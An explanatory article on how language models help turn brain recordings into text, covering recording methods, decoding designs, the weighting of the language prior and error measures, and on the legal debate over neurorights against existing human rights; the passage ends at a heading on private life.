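# Neurorights and the Ethics of Reading Minds with Large Language Models

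## How language models turn brain recordings into text

A brain decoder is a program that estimates what a person perceives, says, imagines or intends from a recording of brain activity. Decoders that produce written sentences often contain a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The main medical purpose of these decoders is to restore communication to people who have lost their speech to paralysis. They do this as part of a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that records brain activity and turns it into text, speech or commands.

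The same technology has intensified an older dispute about mental privacy, meaning protection against others obtaining or inferring the contents of a person's mind without permission. Some lawyers, ethicists and neuroscientists want new "neurorights" to protect the brain and mind. Others think existing human rights are sufficient, doubt that decoding amounts to mind reading, or would rather regulate systems and inferences than brain signals. Much of the disagreement depends on technical questions about what a recording contains, which mental events a decoder works on, and how many of the words it produces come from the person.

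### What the recordings measure

Brain-recording instruments pick up physical traces of nerve cell activity, not words or thoughts themselves. The instruments differ greatly in the speed and detail of the traces they record and in the burden they place on the person.

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. It is cheap, portable and fast. *Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning* (Altaheri, Karray and colleagues, 2025) reports that EEG usually uses 21 to 64 electrodes, read between 128 and 1,000 times a second. The skull weakens and blurs the signal. According to the paper, only about 5% of the original activity reaches the electrodes, where signals from many parts of the brain are mixed with eye and muscle activity.

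Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that currents in the brain produce, and it is about as fast as EEG. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) pooled data from 723 people who read or listened to text, and found that words were easier to recover from MEG than from EEG. The size of that difference is uncertain, because *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) later showed that word timing can account for much of the 2025 system's accuracy. MEG is sensitive to head movement and surrounding magnetic fields, so it is mostly used in laboratories.

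Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes where nerve cells have been active. The person has to lie in a scanner throughout. The scanner measures activity across the brain in small cubes, but slowly. The blood response lags neural activity by seconds, and a decoder may get one image every two seconds, during which an ordinary speaker says perhaps five words. fMRI is therefore poorly suited to identifying individual words, but fairly good for following the general meaning of a passage.

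Electrodes inside the skull give a much clearer signal but require surgery. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (He, Siok and Wang, 2026) compares the main kinds. Microelectrode arrays sit in the cortex and record nearby cells firing. They give the finest detail available, but they cover a small patch and often need recalibrating as the signal drifts. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses a sheet of contacts on the surface of the brain and covers a broad, continuous area. Depth electrodes reach scattered points in three dimensions, including some below the cortex. Siok, Wang and He see long-term implants as realistic only for people with a severe and irreversible loss of speech or movement. Much of the basic research relies on epilepsy patients who have electrodes in place for a short time anyway.

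Each figure in this table comes from a single study that Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) chose as an example in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*. The figures don't show the limits of the methods.

| Method | What it measures | Speed in the example | Detail and coverage | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Voltage on the scalp | 1,024 readings a second | 128 electrodes over the scalp | Portable |
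| MEG | Magnetic fields outside the head | 1,000 readings a second | 208 sensors around the head | Mostly laboratories |
| fMRI | Blood oxygen | One image every 2 seconds | 2.6 mm cubes across the brain | Scanner only |
| ECoG (dense version) | Voltage on the brain's surface | Depends on the analysis | Contacts 0.2 mm wide, 1.33 mm apart | After surgery |
| Depth electrodes | Voltage near contacts deep in the brain | 1,024 or 2,048 readings a second | Scattered points | After surgery |
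| Microelectrode array | Firing of nearby cells | 30,000 readings a second, summarised every 10 milliseconds | 256 electrodes in one patch of speech motor cortex | After surgery, including at home |

Each MEG sensor picks up fields from a wide region, so an array of 208 sensors can tell apart fewer than 208 places in the cortex.

### What a decoder may be aimed at

"Decoding speech from the brain" covers several quite different tasks, and headlines tend to run them together.

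Perceived speech is speech that a person hears or reads. Researchers like it because they already have the transcript and know when the person heard or read each word. Attempted speech is speech that a person tries to produce, whether or not any movement or sound results. Most clinical interfaces decode attempted speech, since a paralysed person can often still try to speak.

Inner speech is speech said silently in the head, with no attempt to move the mouth. Experiments usually cue it by showing a word or sentence on a screen, which the participant repeats inwardly. Even with a cue, some people rehearse the movements of speaking while others imagine the sound of a voice, and Yang and colleagues collect evidence that the two strategies engage the brain differently.

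Spontaneous thought comes without a cue. It may be abbreviated or take the form of an argument with someone absent, and much of it may not be in words. As Yang and colleagues point out, a full sentence rehearsed on instruction therefore represents only a small part of it. The term "intention" needs even more care, because in this literature it mostly refers to motor intention, a signal that a person is about to speak or move, which is far narrower than a plan or a purpose.

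A decoder that works on one of these tasks may not work on another, partly because the brain signals differ in strength and partly because the experiments differ. Yang and colleagues cite recordings from the motor cortex of four people, in which the same words produced related patterns whether the person attempted, imagined or perceived them, but the patterns for imagined words were weaker. They also list a 2016 experiment by Martin and colleagues, in which a decoder used recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain to tell pairs of words apart. It was right 89% of the time for heard words, 86% for spoken words and 58% for imagined words, where guessing gives 50%.

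Training data for inner speech are also hard to label. When a participant listens to an audiobook, researchers can match each stretch of the brain recording to the word that caused it. Inner speech makes no sound, so they can only match the recording to the instruction they gave, which the participant may not have followed, or may have followed at the wrong time. An implant over the speech motor cortex also records only from that area, so it may miss activity elsewhere that carries the meaning of a passage.

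Transfer does happen, as one fMRI decoder trained on recordings of people listening to stories also produced text related to stories they told silently. But each claim of transfer needs its own test, and Yang and colleagues describe what the test should include. If a cue appears on a screen before the person imagines speaking, the experimenter must show that the decoder is reading the imagined speech and not a lingering response to the cue. To support a claim about self-generated speech, the experimenter must use content that the user chose and the decoder had no access to, and must have some way to check that the output conveys what the user meant. This check is very hard to make for spontaneous thought, because it can rely only on the person's own account afterwards.

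### Where the language model comes in

Engineers can add a language model to a decoder at three points. Their choice affects what kinds of mistakes the system makes and how easy those mistakes are to trace.

One method starts with possible text and checks it against the brain recording. The language model takes the words decoded so far and proposes several continuations. The program compares each with the recording, keeps the few that fit best, and repeats the process for the next words. This technique, called beam search, keeps several partial sentences in case the best early match fits poorly later.

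A program trained on a person's earlier recordings can compare the candidates with a new recording in two ways. It can predict the brain activity that each candidate should evoke and measure how close the prediction comes to the real recording. Or it can estimate a meaning from the recording, as a point in a mathematical space where similar meanings lie close together, and choose the candidate nearest to that point. In *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) use such a space, which they built from fMRI recordings of 227 people across Chinese, English and French.

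This design suits fMRI, which is too slow to decode text letter by letter but may still distinguish a phrase about a journey from one about a meal. However, the output can contain only phrases that the language model first generates as candidates, and it will tend to read smoothly whether or not it is right.

**Rescoring candidates.** Faster recordings allow the opposite order, with the brain data supplying the candidates. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding*, describe the usual sequence for implants and attempted speech:

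1. A neural network converts the recording into probabilities for phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another.
2. A small language model, built from statistics on runs of up to five words, assembles the phonemes into candidate sentences.
3. A larger language model scores the candidates again, and the system prints the winner.

Without pruning, there would be too many candidate sequences to evaluate. *iPhoneme* (2026), which describes a decoder for people with the paralysing disease ALS, calculates that a three-second recording with 42 options at each of 19 time steps has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible sequences. Keeping only the best 128 at every step reduces the work to roughly 102,000 evaluations. However, a correct sentence that scores poorly at the start may be discarded before its later words can raise its score.

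Engineers can also restrict the language model to words shortlisted from the brain data. In *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (2026), the MEG decoder picks a shortlist of words for each position, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, scores only those words. The system then chooses a word using a weighted combination of the decoder's and GPT-2's scores. This excludes any word the decoder ranks too low, however plausible it is in context, but the language model can still affect which of the remaining words is chosen. *Brain2Speech-Net* (2026) warns that language models make the output more fluent and grammatical but may also override the neural evidence.

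**Generating from converted brain signals.** An LLM converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does all its computation on these lists. If a program can convert brain activity into lists of the same form, an LLM can take them as input alongside ordinary text.

Zhang and colleagues built such a system, BIT. Its encoder, the part that processes the recording, first learned general patterns from 367 hours of implant recordings, most of them from monkeys performing movement tasks. It then learned to identify phonemes from recordings of people attempting to speak. A small network converts the encoder's output into the numerical format the LLM uses. The LLM receives this converted output, followed by the instruction "decode the above neural activity into an English sentence:", and writes the sentence piece by piece, much as it would answer a typed question. During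 training, the researchers adjusted the encoder, the converter and a small part of the LLM together so that each could adapt to the others.

Joint training is attractive because improving a phoneme decoder on its own does not always produce better sentences, but it makes the system less transparent. A rescoring system gives separate scores for how well the text fits the brain data and how plausible the text is, and an engineer can look at both. BIT mixes the two influences inside a single network, so researchers have to experiment on the system to find out which one produced a given word, for instance by feeding it noise in place of a recording. The newer design has also been less accurate so far. Yang and colleagues report that on a shared test of attempted speech, BIT's encoder made about half as many word errors when it fed a conventional rescoring sequence as it did in the jointly trained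 system.

### Weighing the recording against the prior

Where the two scores are separate, one formula describes how a decoder can combine them:

P(text | recording) ∝ P(recording | text) × P(text)<sup>λ</sup>

The left side is the probability of a text given the recording, which the decoder is meant to estimate. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The program calculates the right side for every candidate text, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. P(recording | text) is the likelihood, or how probable this recording would be if that text were the true one. P(text) is the language prior, the probability that the language model gives the text before any brain signal is taken into account. The exponent λ (lambda) is the weight on the prior. At λ = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. At λ = 0 the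 prior has no effect, and above 1 it has more weight than it would under Bayes' rule.

Suppose a paralysed woman tries to say "take me to the garden", and the decoder is down to two candidates. The recording favours "take me to the garden" over "take me to the doctor" by 3 to 2. The language model has learned from text in which patients ask for doctors far more often than for gardens, and its prior favours "doctor" by 10 to 1. With λ = 1:

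- "garden": 3 × 1 = 3
- "doctor": 2 × 10 = 20

The system prints "take me to the doctor", which it gives a probability of 20/23, or about 87%, even though the brain evidence favoured the correct word, "garden". The evidence would have had to favour "garden" by more than 10 to 1 to change the output.

The weight in this example is realistic, since *iPhoneme* also sets its λ to 1.0. Lowering λ to 0.5 shrinks the prior's advantage from 10 to about 3.2 and gives "doctor" a probability of roughly 68%. Below about λ = 0.18, the system prints "garden" instead.

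The system was working as intended when it produced the original result. If people in this woman's position do ask for the doctor ten times as often, "doctor" is the better guess from such an ambiguous recording, and a system that guesses this way will be right more often than one that ignores context. Its errors affect people who want to say something unusual. These errors are also hard for others to spot, because the system favors plausible sentences.

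Real systems usually use logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum of a brain score and λ times the logarithm of the text's probability. Jayalath and Parker Jones use this form for words that a person heard during MEG recording. Their brain score measures how close the decoder's estimate is to each word in a space of meanings. Because this score is not a true likelihood, theory does not require λ to be 1, and they chose its value by trying several on practice sentences.

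### Counting the errors

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER). It counts the changes that separate the decoder's output from the true sentence, and divides them by the length of the true sentence:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate (WER) is (S + D + I)/N, where S, D and I are the numbers of words substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words in the true sentence. If the true sentence is "take me to the garden" and the system prints "take me to the doctor", it has substituted one word in five, a WER of 20%. If it prints "please take me to doctor", it has inserted "please", deleted "the" and substituted "doctor" for "garden", a WER of 3/5, or 60%. Because insertions count as errors, WER can exceed 100%. Yang and colleagues list one MEG system at 192.5%, partly because its sentences were too long.

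The character error rate (CER) is calculated the same way, but with characters instead of words. "Garden" and "doctor" have no letter in common at the same position, so turning one into the other takes six substitutions. The true sentence has 21 characters, including spaces, so the CER is 6/21, or about 29%. A word with only a small spelling error adds little to the CER, which makes the measure suitable for systems that decode letters or sounds.

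Neither measure reflects how much a mistake matters. Swapping "garden" for "doctor" counts for the same 20% as swapping "the" for "a". Decoders designed to capture the gist of a passage score badly on both measures even when they succeed, so their developers often report how similar the meaning is instead. But a paraphrase can score highly on similarity even if it changes a name or drops a "not".

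An error rate also reflects the whole system, including the prior, as Jayalath and Parker Jones show by varying the prior's weight. They tested 100 short sentences of the kind a patient might need, drawn from a vocabulary of 92 words. They assembled each sentence from separate MEG recordings of one listener hearing the individual words, with five recordings per word, and gave the decoder the number of words in each sentence.

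| Weight on the language prior (λ) | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 74.3% |
| 0.25 | 40.8% |
| 0.5 | 36.6% |
| 1 | 47.7% |
| 2 | 59.7% |

Without a language-model prior, the decoder gets about three words in four wrong. Giving the prior moderate weight halves the errors, but giving it heavy weight brings many of them back. The researchers selected a lower weight as they combined more recordings of each word, which made the brain evidence more reliable. The prior also depends on the instruction given to the language model. With the same brain data, a generic instruction gave an error rate of 55.2%, and one that described the patient-care setting gave 36.6%.

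## The case for new rights over the brain and mind

The demand for new rights over the mind predates today's decoders and grew out of arguments about drugs as well as brain scans. In 2000 two American civil-rights activists, Richard Glen Boire and Wrye Sententia, introduced the term "cognitive liberty" for a person's freedom to control their own mental processes. Boire wanted society to recognise it immediately as a "fundamental human right". Sommaggio, Mazzocca and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive liberty. A first step towards a human neuro-rights declaration*, quote his reasons: computers were getting faster and smaller, cameras were spreading through public places, scientists were about to publish a draft of the human genome, and the United States was fighting a war on drugs. Campaigners later used the term to oppose forced psychiatric treatment and to support decriminalising psychoactive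 drugs.

In *Neuroethical Considerations*, Sententia (2004) proposed cognitive liberty as a standard for judging technologies that monitor or alter thinking. The standard leaves as many decisions as possible to the individual. She defined cognitive liberty as a right to control one's own consciousness and thought processes, and saw it as an update of freedom of thought. The Center for Cognitive Liberty & Ethics, an activist group, took the idea to court by filing a brief in *Sell v. United States*, a Supreme Court case about whether the government may forcibly medicate a defendant to make him fit for trial. The law-review article *Cognitive Compelling Interests* cites the brief's short discussion of which government interests might override the right.

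The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz later divided cognitive liberty into a right to alter one's mind with neurotechnology and a right to refuse to do so. Both rights matter for brain decoders. A paralysed woman who wants a speech implant relies on the right to use the technology, while an employee whose manager wants her to wear a headset relies on the right to refuse.

### Four rights, then five

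Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, thought that cognitive liberty alone could not cover every threat. They kept it as a narrow right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology. But someone could also record or influence a person's brain without that person noticing, which involves no coercion, so Ienca and Andorno added three more rights.

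A right to mental privacy would protect people against others obtaining their brain information without permission or spreading it. Ordinary privacy rules mostly deal with information that already exists outside a person's head. This right would protect information before the person has spoken or written it, and would also cover brain activity outside conscious control.

The right to mental integrity protects people against harmful interference. Under Ienca and Andorno's definition, an act threatens mental integrity only if it directly accesses and manipulates neural signals, is done without the person's informed consent, and causes physical or psychological harm.

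The right to psychological continuity protects a person's identity, meaning the coherence of their habitual thoughts, preferences and choices, against changes that others make without consent. Unlike the right to mental integrity, it applies even when the change causes no harm. Ienca and Andorno's main examples come from brain stimulation. They cite a study of patients with deep brain stimulation implants, which send electrical pulses into the brain. More than half of the patients said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery.

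A decoder that only reads brain activity mainly raises concerns about mental privacy and cognitive liberty. The rights to integrity and continuity mostly concern devices that write to the brain. However, Ienca and Andorno include under mental integrity the risk that an attacker could override a brain-computer interface user's signals and take control of a phone or wheelchair. With a speech interface, the same attack would make the device say things the user didn't intend. This example doesn't fit their definition well, because an attacker could do this without changing anything in the brain.

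About half a year after that paper, 25 researchers led by the neurobiologist Rafael Yuste and the philosopher Sara Goering published their own proposal in *Nature*. The proposal named four areas of concern (privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation, and bias) and called for protective clauses in international treaties. *On Neurorights* (Ienca, 2021) describes it as the text that moved the subject from legal analysis to political campaigning. In 2021 Yuste and two human rights lawyers, Jared Genser and Stephanie Herrmann, developed these concerns into five rights. The table compares the two lists, using the summary of the five rights in *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024).

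| Interest at stake | Ienca and Andorno's four rights | Yuste's five rights |
|---|---|---|
| Control over one's mind | Cognitive liberty: refusing coercive neurotechnology | Agency: freedom of thought and free will to choose one's actions |
| Mental information | Mental privacy: no access to brain information without permission | Mental privacy: keeping mental activity from disclosure |
| Harm to the mind | Mental integrity: no harmful, unauthorised manipulation of neural activity | No separate right |
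| Sense of self | Psychological continuity: no imposed changes to identity | Identity: control over one's mental integrity and sense of self |
| Sharing the benefits | None | Fair access to mental augmentation |
| Prejudice in the technology | None | Protection from algorithmic bias |

The lists overlap most on mental privacy, the right that brain decoders threaten most directly. They differ more on freedom. Ienca objects that agency, freedom of thought and free will are separate concepts, and that agency and free will are abilities. Showing that people have an ability does not show that they have a right to it. He also separates the two rights about the self. In his view, psychological continuity is close to cognitive liberty and freedom of thought, while the right to identity, as Yuste and the two lawyers defined it in 2021, appears to be a precondition for physical and mental integrity.

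Fair access and protection from bias concern how society builds and distributes the technology, so they are not specific to the mind. Ienca treats them as supporting conditions for the other rights, and notes that people also demand protection from bias in financial software and chatbots. That demand applies to decoders too, because a language prior disadvantages people who say unusual things.

Both camps claim to have coined the word "neurorights". Genser and colleagues credit the Morningside Group, the researchers behind the *Nature* article, while Ienca dates the first use to a piece he and Andorno published in April 2017.

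Advocates have given different answers on whether neurorights would be new rights. The 2021 article by Yuste and the two lawyers had "New Human Rights" in its subtitle. Three years later, Genser and colleagues wrote that advocates are not asking for new rights, only for further interpretation of existing human rights law to guide national legislation. Ienca and Andorno left both options open in 2017, and by 2021 Ienca thought it simplest to treat neurorights as interpretations of existing rights unless a candidate passes a test for being a new one. Proposals therefore range from new treaty clauses to official guidance on existing treaties. Advocates agree that the law should explicitly mention the brain and mind, as Chile's constitution has done since 2021.

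### Farahany's single right

Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, returns to cognitive liberty as the main idea. She defines it as a right to self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences, which includes both using neurotechnology and being free from interference. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Cognitive Liberty* lists its three parts as mental privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination. (The lab also credits Farahany with coining the term, which Boire and Sententia were using more than twenty years earlier.)

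Her version improves on a list of protections alone because it also gives weight to people who want the technology. *The Battle for Your Brain* (2024), an article in the journal *Judicature* on her argument, mentions both employers who track workers' attention and moods and wearable devices that relieve migraines. A general ban on brain sensors would stop the tracking but also take away the migraine treatment. A right to self-determination lets the patient use the device and the worker decline it.

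Declining to use neurotechnology is harder for people with little power. Genser and colleagues describe a Chinese primary school that received 50 headbands from an investor in BrainCo, a neurotechnology company, and reportedly used them to monitor pupils' concentration. The data went to the teacher and the company's server, but not to the parents. BrainCo replied that the headbands were for training concentration, not monitoring it. The programme stopped after a *Wall Street Journal* video about it drew more than a million viewers.

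### The argument in steps

The different versions share an argument with four steps:

1. The mind has been the last private domain.
2. Brain decoders and other neurotechnologies are opening it to outsiders.
3. Lawmakers wrote existing law without this possibility in mind, and it leaves gaps.
4. If governments wait, companies and public authorities will entrench the practice.

The argument for a right also needs the moral premise that control over one's own mind matters enough to justify placing duties on everyone else. Proponents defend this premise by saying that every other freedom depends on the mind, since a person who cannot think freely has little use for freedom of speech or religion.

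The claim that the mind is the last private domain rests partly on history, because people have long been able to keep a thought secret by not expressing it. Ienca and Andorno admit that interrogators and polygraph examiners tried to get around this long before brain imaging, but argue that they had to work from speech, behaviour or pulse, and did so inaccurately. By their own account, neurotechnology differs from these methods in degree, because it gives more direct access to the underlying processes.

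They offer three reasons for treating brain information as special. First, it is hard to separate from its source. A person can lock up a diary and go on thinking, but protecting brain information means protecting the brain activity that produces it. Second, privacy normally depends on people choosing what to reveal, and a brain recording may include things they did not choose to reveal or don't know about. This makes consent difficult, because people can't judge what they are giving away. Third, brain signals can identify people. In one experiment, a computer recognised 45 volunteers with 94% accuracy from their brain responses to a list of acronyms.

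Whether decoders can expose private thoughts is an empirical question, and in 2017 there was little evidence that they could. Ienca and Andorno cite an experiment in which participants secretly decided whether to add or subtract two numbers, and researchers identified the choice from brain activity 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They concede that brain imaging "cannot really 'read' thoughts" and only supports inferences from differences in brain activity, but they argue that an inference can still expose something private if it is accurate enough. That is reasonable, but it means this step of their argument depends on how accurately decoders can infer the kind of thought in question.

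The step about existing law mixes fact and interpretation. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights dates from 1948 and doesn't mention neurotechnology. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects mental integrity, but its detailed requirements concern medicine and biology. Whether this leaves a gap depends on how broadly judges will interpret general wording, and many human rights lawyers think it can be interpreted broadly enough. The gap is easier to see in consumer law. Genser and colleagues point out that in the United States, health privacy law protects a brain recording made in a clinic, but the same device, sold for "wellness", could collect the same data at home without that protection.

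The step about waiting is a forecast. Genser and colleagues base it on consumer genetic testing, where companies built databases of millions of people and shared data with drug companies and police before most customers had thought about it. In *Mental privacy* (2025), Szoszkiewicz and Yuste add a legal argument for acting early, the precautionary principle, which holds that when credible evidence points to serious or irreversible harm, states should act without waiting for scientific certainty. They suggest monitoring headsets after they go on sale, compulsory human rights assessments, and perhaps temporary bans on the most controversial devices, but they also warn against alarmism and overregulation. The principle still requires evidence, since someone has to decide when a danger is credible.

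Supporters of new rights also disagree about how strong the protection should be. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste argue that if thought is inviolable, the data from which others can infer it should be inviolable too. Freedom of thought is an absolute right in international law, so taken literally, their argument would rule out even court-ordered brain scans. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe has called for such a ban, which would make the skull "a domain of absolute privacy". Ienca and Andorno instead treat mental privacy like other privacy rights, which governments may limit for good reason. They see some case for compulsory scans when a court has grounds to suspect a serious crime, but they hesitate because a scan could reveal what a suspect had refused to say, which could make the right against self-incrimination meaningless.

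A common objection to any new right is "rights inflation", the worry that if every desirable thing becomes a human right, people will stop taking human rights seriously. Ienca and Andorno accept that this is a danger and use a test from the philosopher James Nickel. A new right must protect something very important against a common and serious threat, impose justifiable burdens, and be feasible in most countries. They state that their four rights pass, but do not check each right against each requirement. The requirement of a common threat is the hardest for mental privacy to meet. Few people have been near a decoder that produces sentences, so whether the threat is common depends largely on whether cheap sensors can do something similar.

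### What language models add

Language models strengthen this part of the case because they reduce how much information a sensor must provide. Suppose a decoder must pick the next word from a vocabulary of 50,000. A weak signal could not realistically identify the right one. If a language model uses the preceding words to narrow the choice to 20 likely words, the signal only has to favour one of those 20. A recording that was useless by itself could then help produce readable text.

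If this works well enough, poor signal quality will no longer protect people who wear cheap devices. It would also make storing data riskier. A company that records brain activity today to measure attention may be unable to extract anything else, but the recording will still exist when better software arrives. Genser and colleagues warn that companies could reuse such data for purposes the customer never agreed to, including the diagnosis of brain disease. They estimate, without giving a source, that a typical consumer device may need only one ten-thousandth of the data it records.

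Szoszkiewicz and Yuste go further and write that consumer devices on the scalp can already infer "inner language". Their evidence is weaker than this claim. In the main EEG language study they cite, a decoder trained on 175 hours of recordings correctly identified almost half of 512 spoken phrases. That is far above chance, and accuracy rose with more data, which supports their concern about large databases. But the phrases were spoken aloud rather than silently, the decoder chose from a fixed set, and few customers will supply 175 hours of labelled recordings.

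They also cite an fMRI decoder that reconstructed the gist of stories people had heard, but no consumer device contains an fMRI scanner. Genser and colleagues predicted in 2024 that non-surgical devices for dictating text by thought would probably arrive within a few years. They may be right, but these experiments don't show that a wearable headset can read silent speech.

The use of a language model also complicates the privacy argument, because the more words the model supplies, the less the text reveals about the person. A fluent sentence produced from a weak brain signal may be a serious intrusion or mostly a guess, and researchers can tell which only by testing the system with the brain data removed.

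### What 30 companies' policies allow

The claim that bad practice is already taking hold depends heavily on Genser and colleagues' study of consumer companies. They searched the internet for devices that measure brain activity and can be bought without going through a doctor or researcher, and found 30 companies selling them. Nearly all sold EEG devices, mostly for meditation, sleep or concentration. They collected the companies' privacy policies and user agreements, and from August 2023 wrote to each company up to three times to ask for further documents. Only 11 replied. Two researchers separately coded each document, with a third to settle disagreements, and compared the results with six data protection standards, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation.

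| What the company's documents state | Companies out of 30 |
|---|---|
| It collects brain data, under any name | 13 |
| It can share personal information with third parties | 20 |
| It cannot share data | 1 |
| It sells data (implied) | 2 |
| It does not sell data | 4 |
| Customers can delete data, at least in some circumstances | 14 |
| It uses encryption | 6 |
| It will notify customers of a security breach | 5 |

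The study's best-known finding is that 29 of the 30 companies appear to have access to customers' brain data without meaningful limits. The exception is g.tec, whose Unicorn headset sends recordings only to the customer's own computer, which the researchers learned from an email rather than a policy. For the other companies, they presumed access even where the documents didn't mention it. At least one of those cases is doubtful by the researchers' own account, because FocusCalm's policy states that EEG data stays on the user's device and that the app deletes it after each session. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste overstate the result further when they write that all the companies take possession of all the user's neural data.

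The study also reports that 29 companies "can and may" share data. Twenty of them state that they can share personal information in some circumstances, often with their service providers. The other nine have no clear statement, and the researchers assume that they probably share data.

Companies disagree about whether a brain recording is personal information, so even the 20 explicit policies don't show that 20 companies share brain recordings. EMOTIV, which makes EEG headsets, says it is not, because EEG data alone cannot identify anyone. Healium, which sells a meditation headset, says it is. This ambiguity can leave customers worse off. OpenBCI reserves the right to disclose information that doesn't identify the user "without restriction", and under such a policy, a company that considers brain data non-identifying could share it freely.

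These findings support a complaint about consent more firmly than one about surveillance. Seventeen of the 30 companies had no public document that mentioned the brain data their products collect, so a careful customer could not have found out what would happen to it. The researchers did not inspect data transfers or test what anyone could decode from the recordings, and they make no claim about the companies' intentions. They also cite earlier reviews that found little evidence for many of the devices' advertised effects, which should temper fears about what the data reveal today. The study comes from an interested party. Yuste chairs the Neurorights Foundation, which published it, and Genser is the foundation's outside general counsel.

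The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, examined 271 neurotechnology companies and found an accelerating shift to consumer products since 2018, including earbuds and glasses with sensors. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *The neurotech booth at RightsCon that never happened* (2026) describes a more recent project on wellness devices, which again found ambiguous privacy policies. It found that brain recordings cross borders and that companies reserve the right to reuse them. The project also set out to study the data flows themselves, which Genser and colleagues had not attempted.

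## The case for relying on existing human rights

Many lawyers accept that brain decoders could threaten the mind but oppose new rights. They want courts, treaty bodies and legislatures to apply existing rights instead. *Chile's 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment* (2026), which argues against this view, calls it the dominant position in the neurorights literature.

In *Novel Neurorights* (2022), Christoph Bublitz examined the five rights that Yuste and his colleagues were promoting. He concluded that governments should adopt none of them and asked the campaigners to stop lobbying. He agrees that nobody in 1948 could have foreseen neurotechnology, but denies that this leaves a gap in human rights law. Drafters write human rights in general terms so that the rights will apply to cases nobody foresaw. A ban on torture, for instance, covers instruments invented later. Courts also treat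 many human rights treaties as "living documents" and develop their meaning as circumstances change. Bublitz therefore thinks that anyone who wants a new right must show where the existing ones fail.

### A suspect in a headset

Suppose police investigating a robbery order a suspect to wear an EEG headset, show her photographs of places near the scene, and feed the recording to a language model. The model prints "I threw the bag in the river", but she denies thinking this. Nobody has shown that a headset can read silent thoughts in this way, but the example can show how each existing right would apply.

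The relevant rights come mainly from two treaties. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) is a United Nations treaty, and a body of independent experts called the Human Rights Committee monitors it. The European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) covers most of Europe, and the European Court of Human Rights enforces it.

| Right | Main provisions | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of thought | ICCPR Article 18; ECHR Article 9 | None on the inner part |
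| Private life | ICCPR Article 17; ECHR Article 8; EU Charter Articles 7 and 8 | States may interfere if the interference is lawful and proportionate |
| Bodily and mental integrity | EU Charter Article 3; American Convention on Human Rights Article 5; ECHR Article 8, through case law | Under the ECHR, the same as for private life |
| Not incriminating oneself | ICCPR Article 14(3)(g); ECHR Article 6, through case law | Normally covers only people facing a criminal charge |

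### Freedom of thought

Lawyers divide this freedom into two parts. The inner part, the *forum internum*, is the freedom to have thoughts and beliefs and to change them. The outer part, the *forum externum*, is the freedom to act on a religion or belief, for example by worshipping in public. A state may restrict worship to protect public safety, but it may never interfere with the inner part, even in a national emergency. The United Nations Human Rights Committee concluded from this in its 1993 *General comment No. 22*, its official interpretation of Article 18, that "no one can be compelled to reveal his thoughts". If the sentence about the river is a thought in this sense, the police order is illegal however serious the robbery was.

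It is unclear whether a memory of throwing away a bag counts as a thought. Shaheed (2021), in *Freedom of thought*, surveyed the right to freedom of thought for the UN General Assembly and found that international law does not define "thought". The European Court has said that Article 9 covers only "views that attain a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance", and such a memory is hardly a view. Some scholars favour a much broader reading that would include emotions, dreams and a decision about which film to watch.

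*Forensic Brain-Reading and Mental Privacy in European Human Rights Law* (Ligthart, Douglas and colleagues, 2020) shows a problem with the broad reading of freedom of thought by comparing brain-reading with witness testimony. Courts order witnesses to remember what they saw and report it truthfully, and the law does not normally treat this as a breach of freedom of thought. If every memory had absolute protection against forced disclosure, it would be hard to explain why courts may do this. A memory test, however, makes the person attend to a picture and react to it at a set moment, which may intrude further on free thinking than a question does. It also produces surplus data that someone could analyse again years later.

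If the suspect is right and the decoder made a mistake, a rule against forcing people to reveal their thoughts, read literally, does not apply, because the decoded sentence reveals none. Two UN documents still point towards protection. Shaheed writes that punishing people for their thoughts may violate freedom of thought whether or not anyone identified those thoughts accurately. The Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), on the related freedom of opinion, forbids impairing a person's rights because of their "actual, perceived or supposed opinions".

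Both passages fit the case of a worker whose employer fires her after concluding from headset data that she supports a union. They fit the suspect's case less well, because the police want to punish her for a robbery, not for a thought, and would use the supposed memory only as evidence.

A stronger argument for protecting the suspect rests on the order compelling her to wear the headset. A judge reviewing that order beforehand cannot know whether the decoder's output will be accurate. If protection depended on accuracy, she would have less protection against a bad decoder than against a good one. To prove the output wrong, she would also have to tell the police what she had really been thinking. It makes more sense to prohibit the compulsion regardless of the output.

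Little case law supports this argument. When Shaheed reported in 2021, the Human Rights Committee had considered at most one complaint about freedom of thought, and the European Court had tended to avoid the subject. Bublitz himself told Shaheed's inquiry that people had described the right as "the only human right without any real application". The scarcity of precedent makes the right harder to rely on, but it also leaves courts free to develop it.

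### Private life

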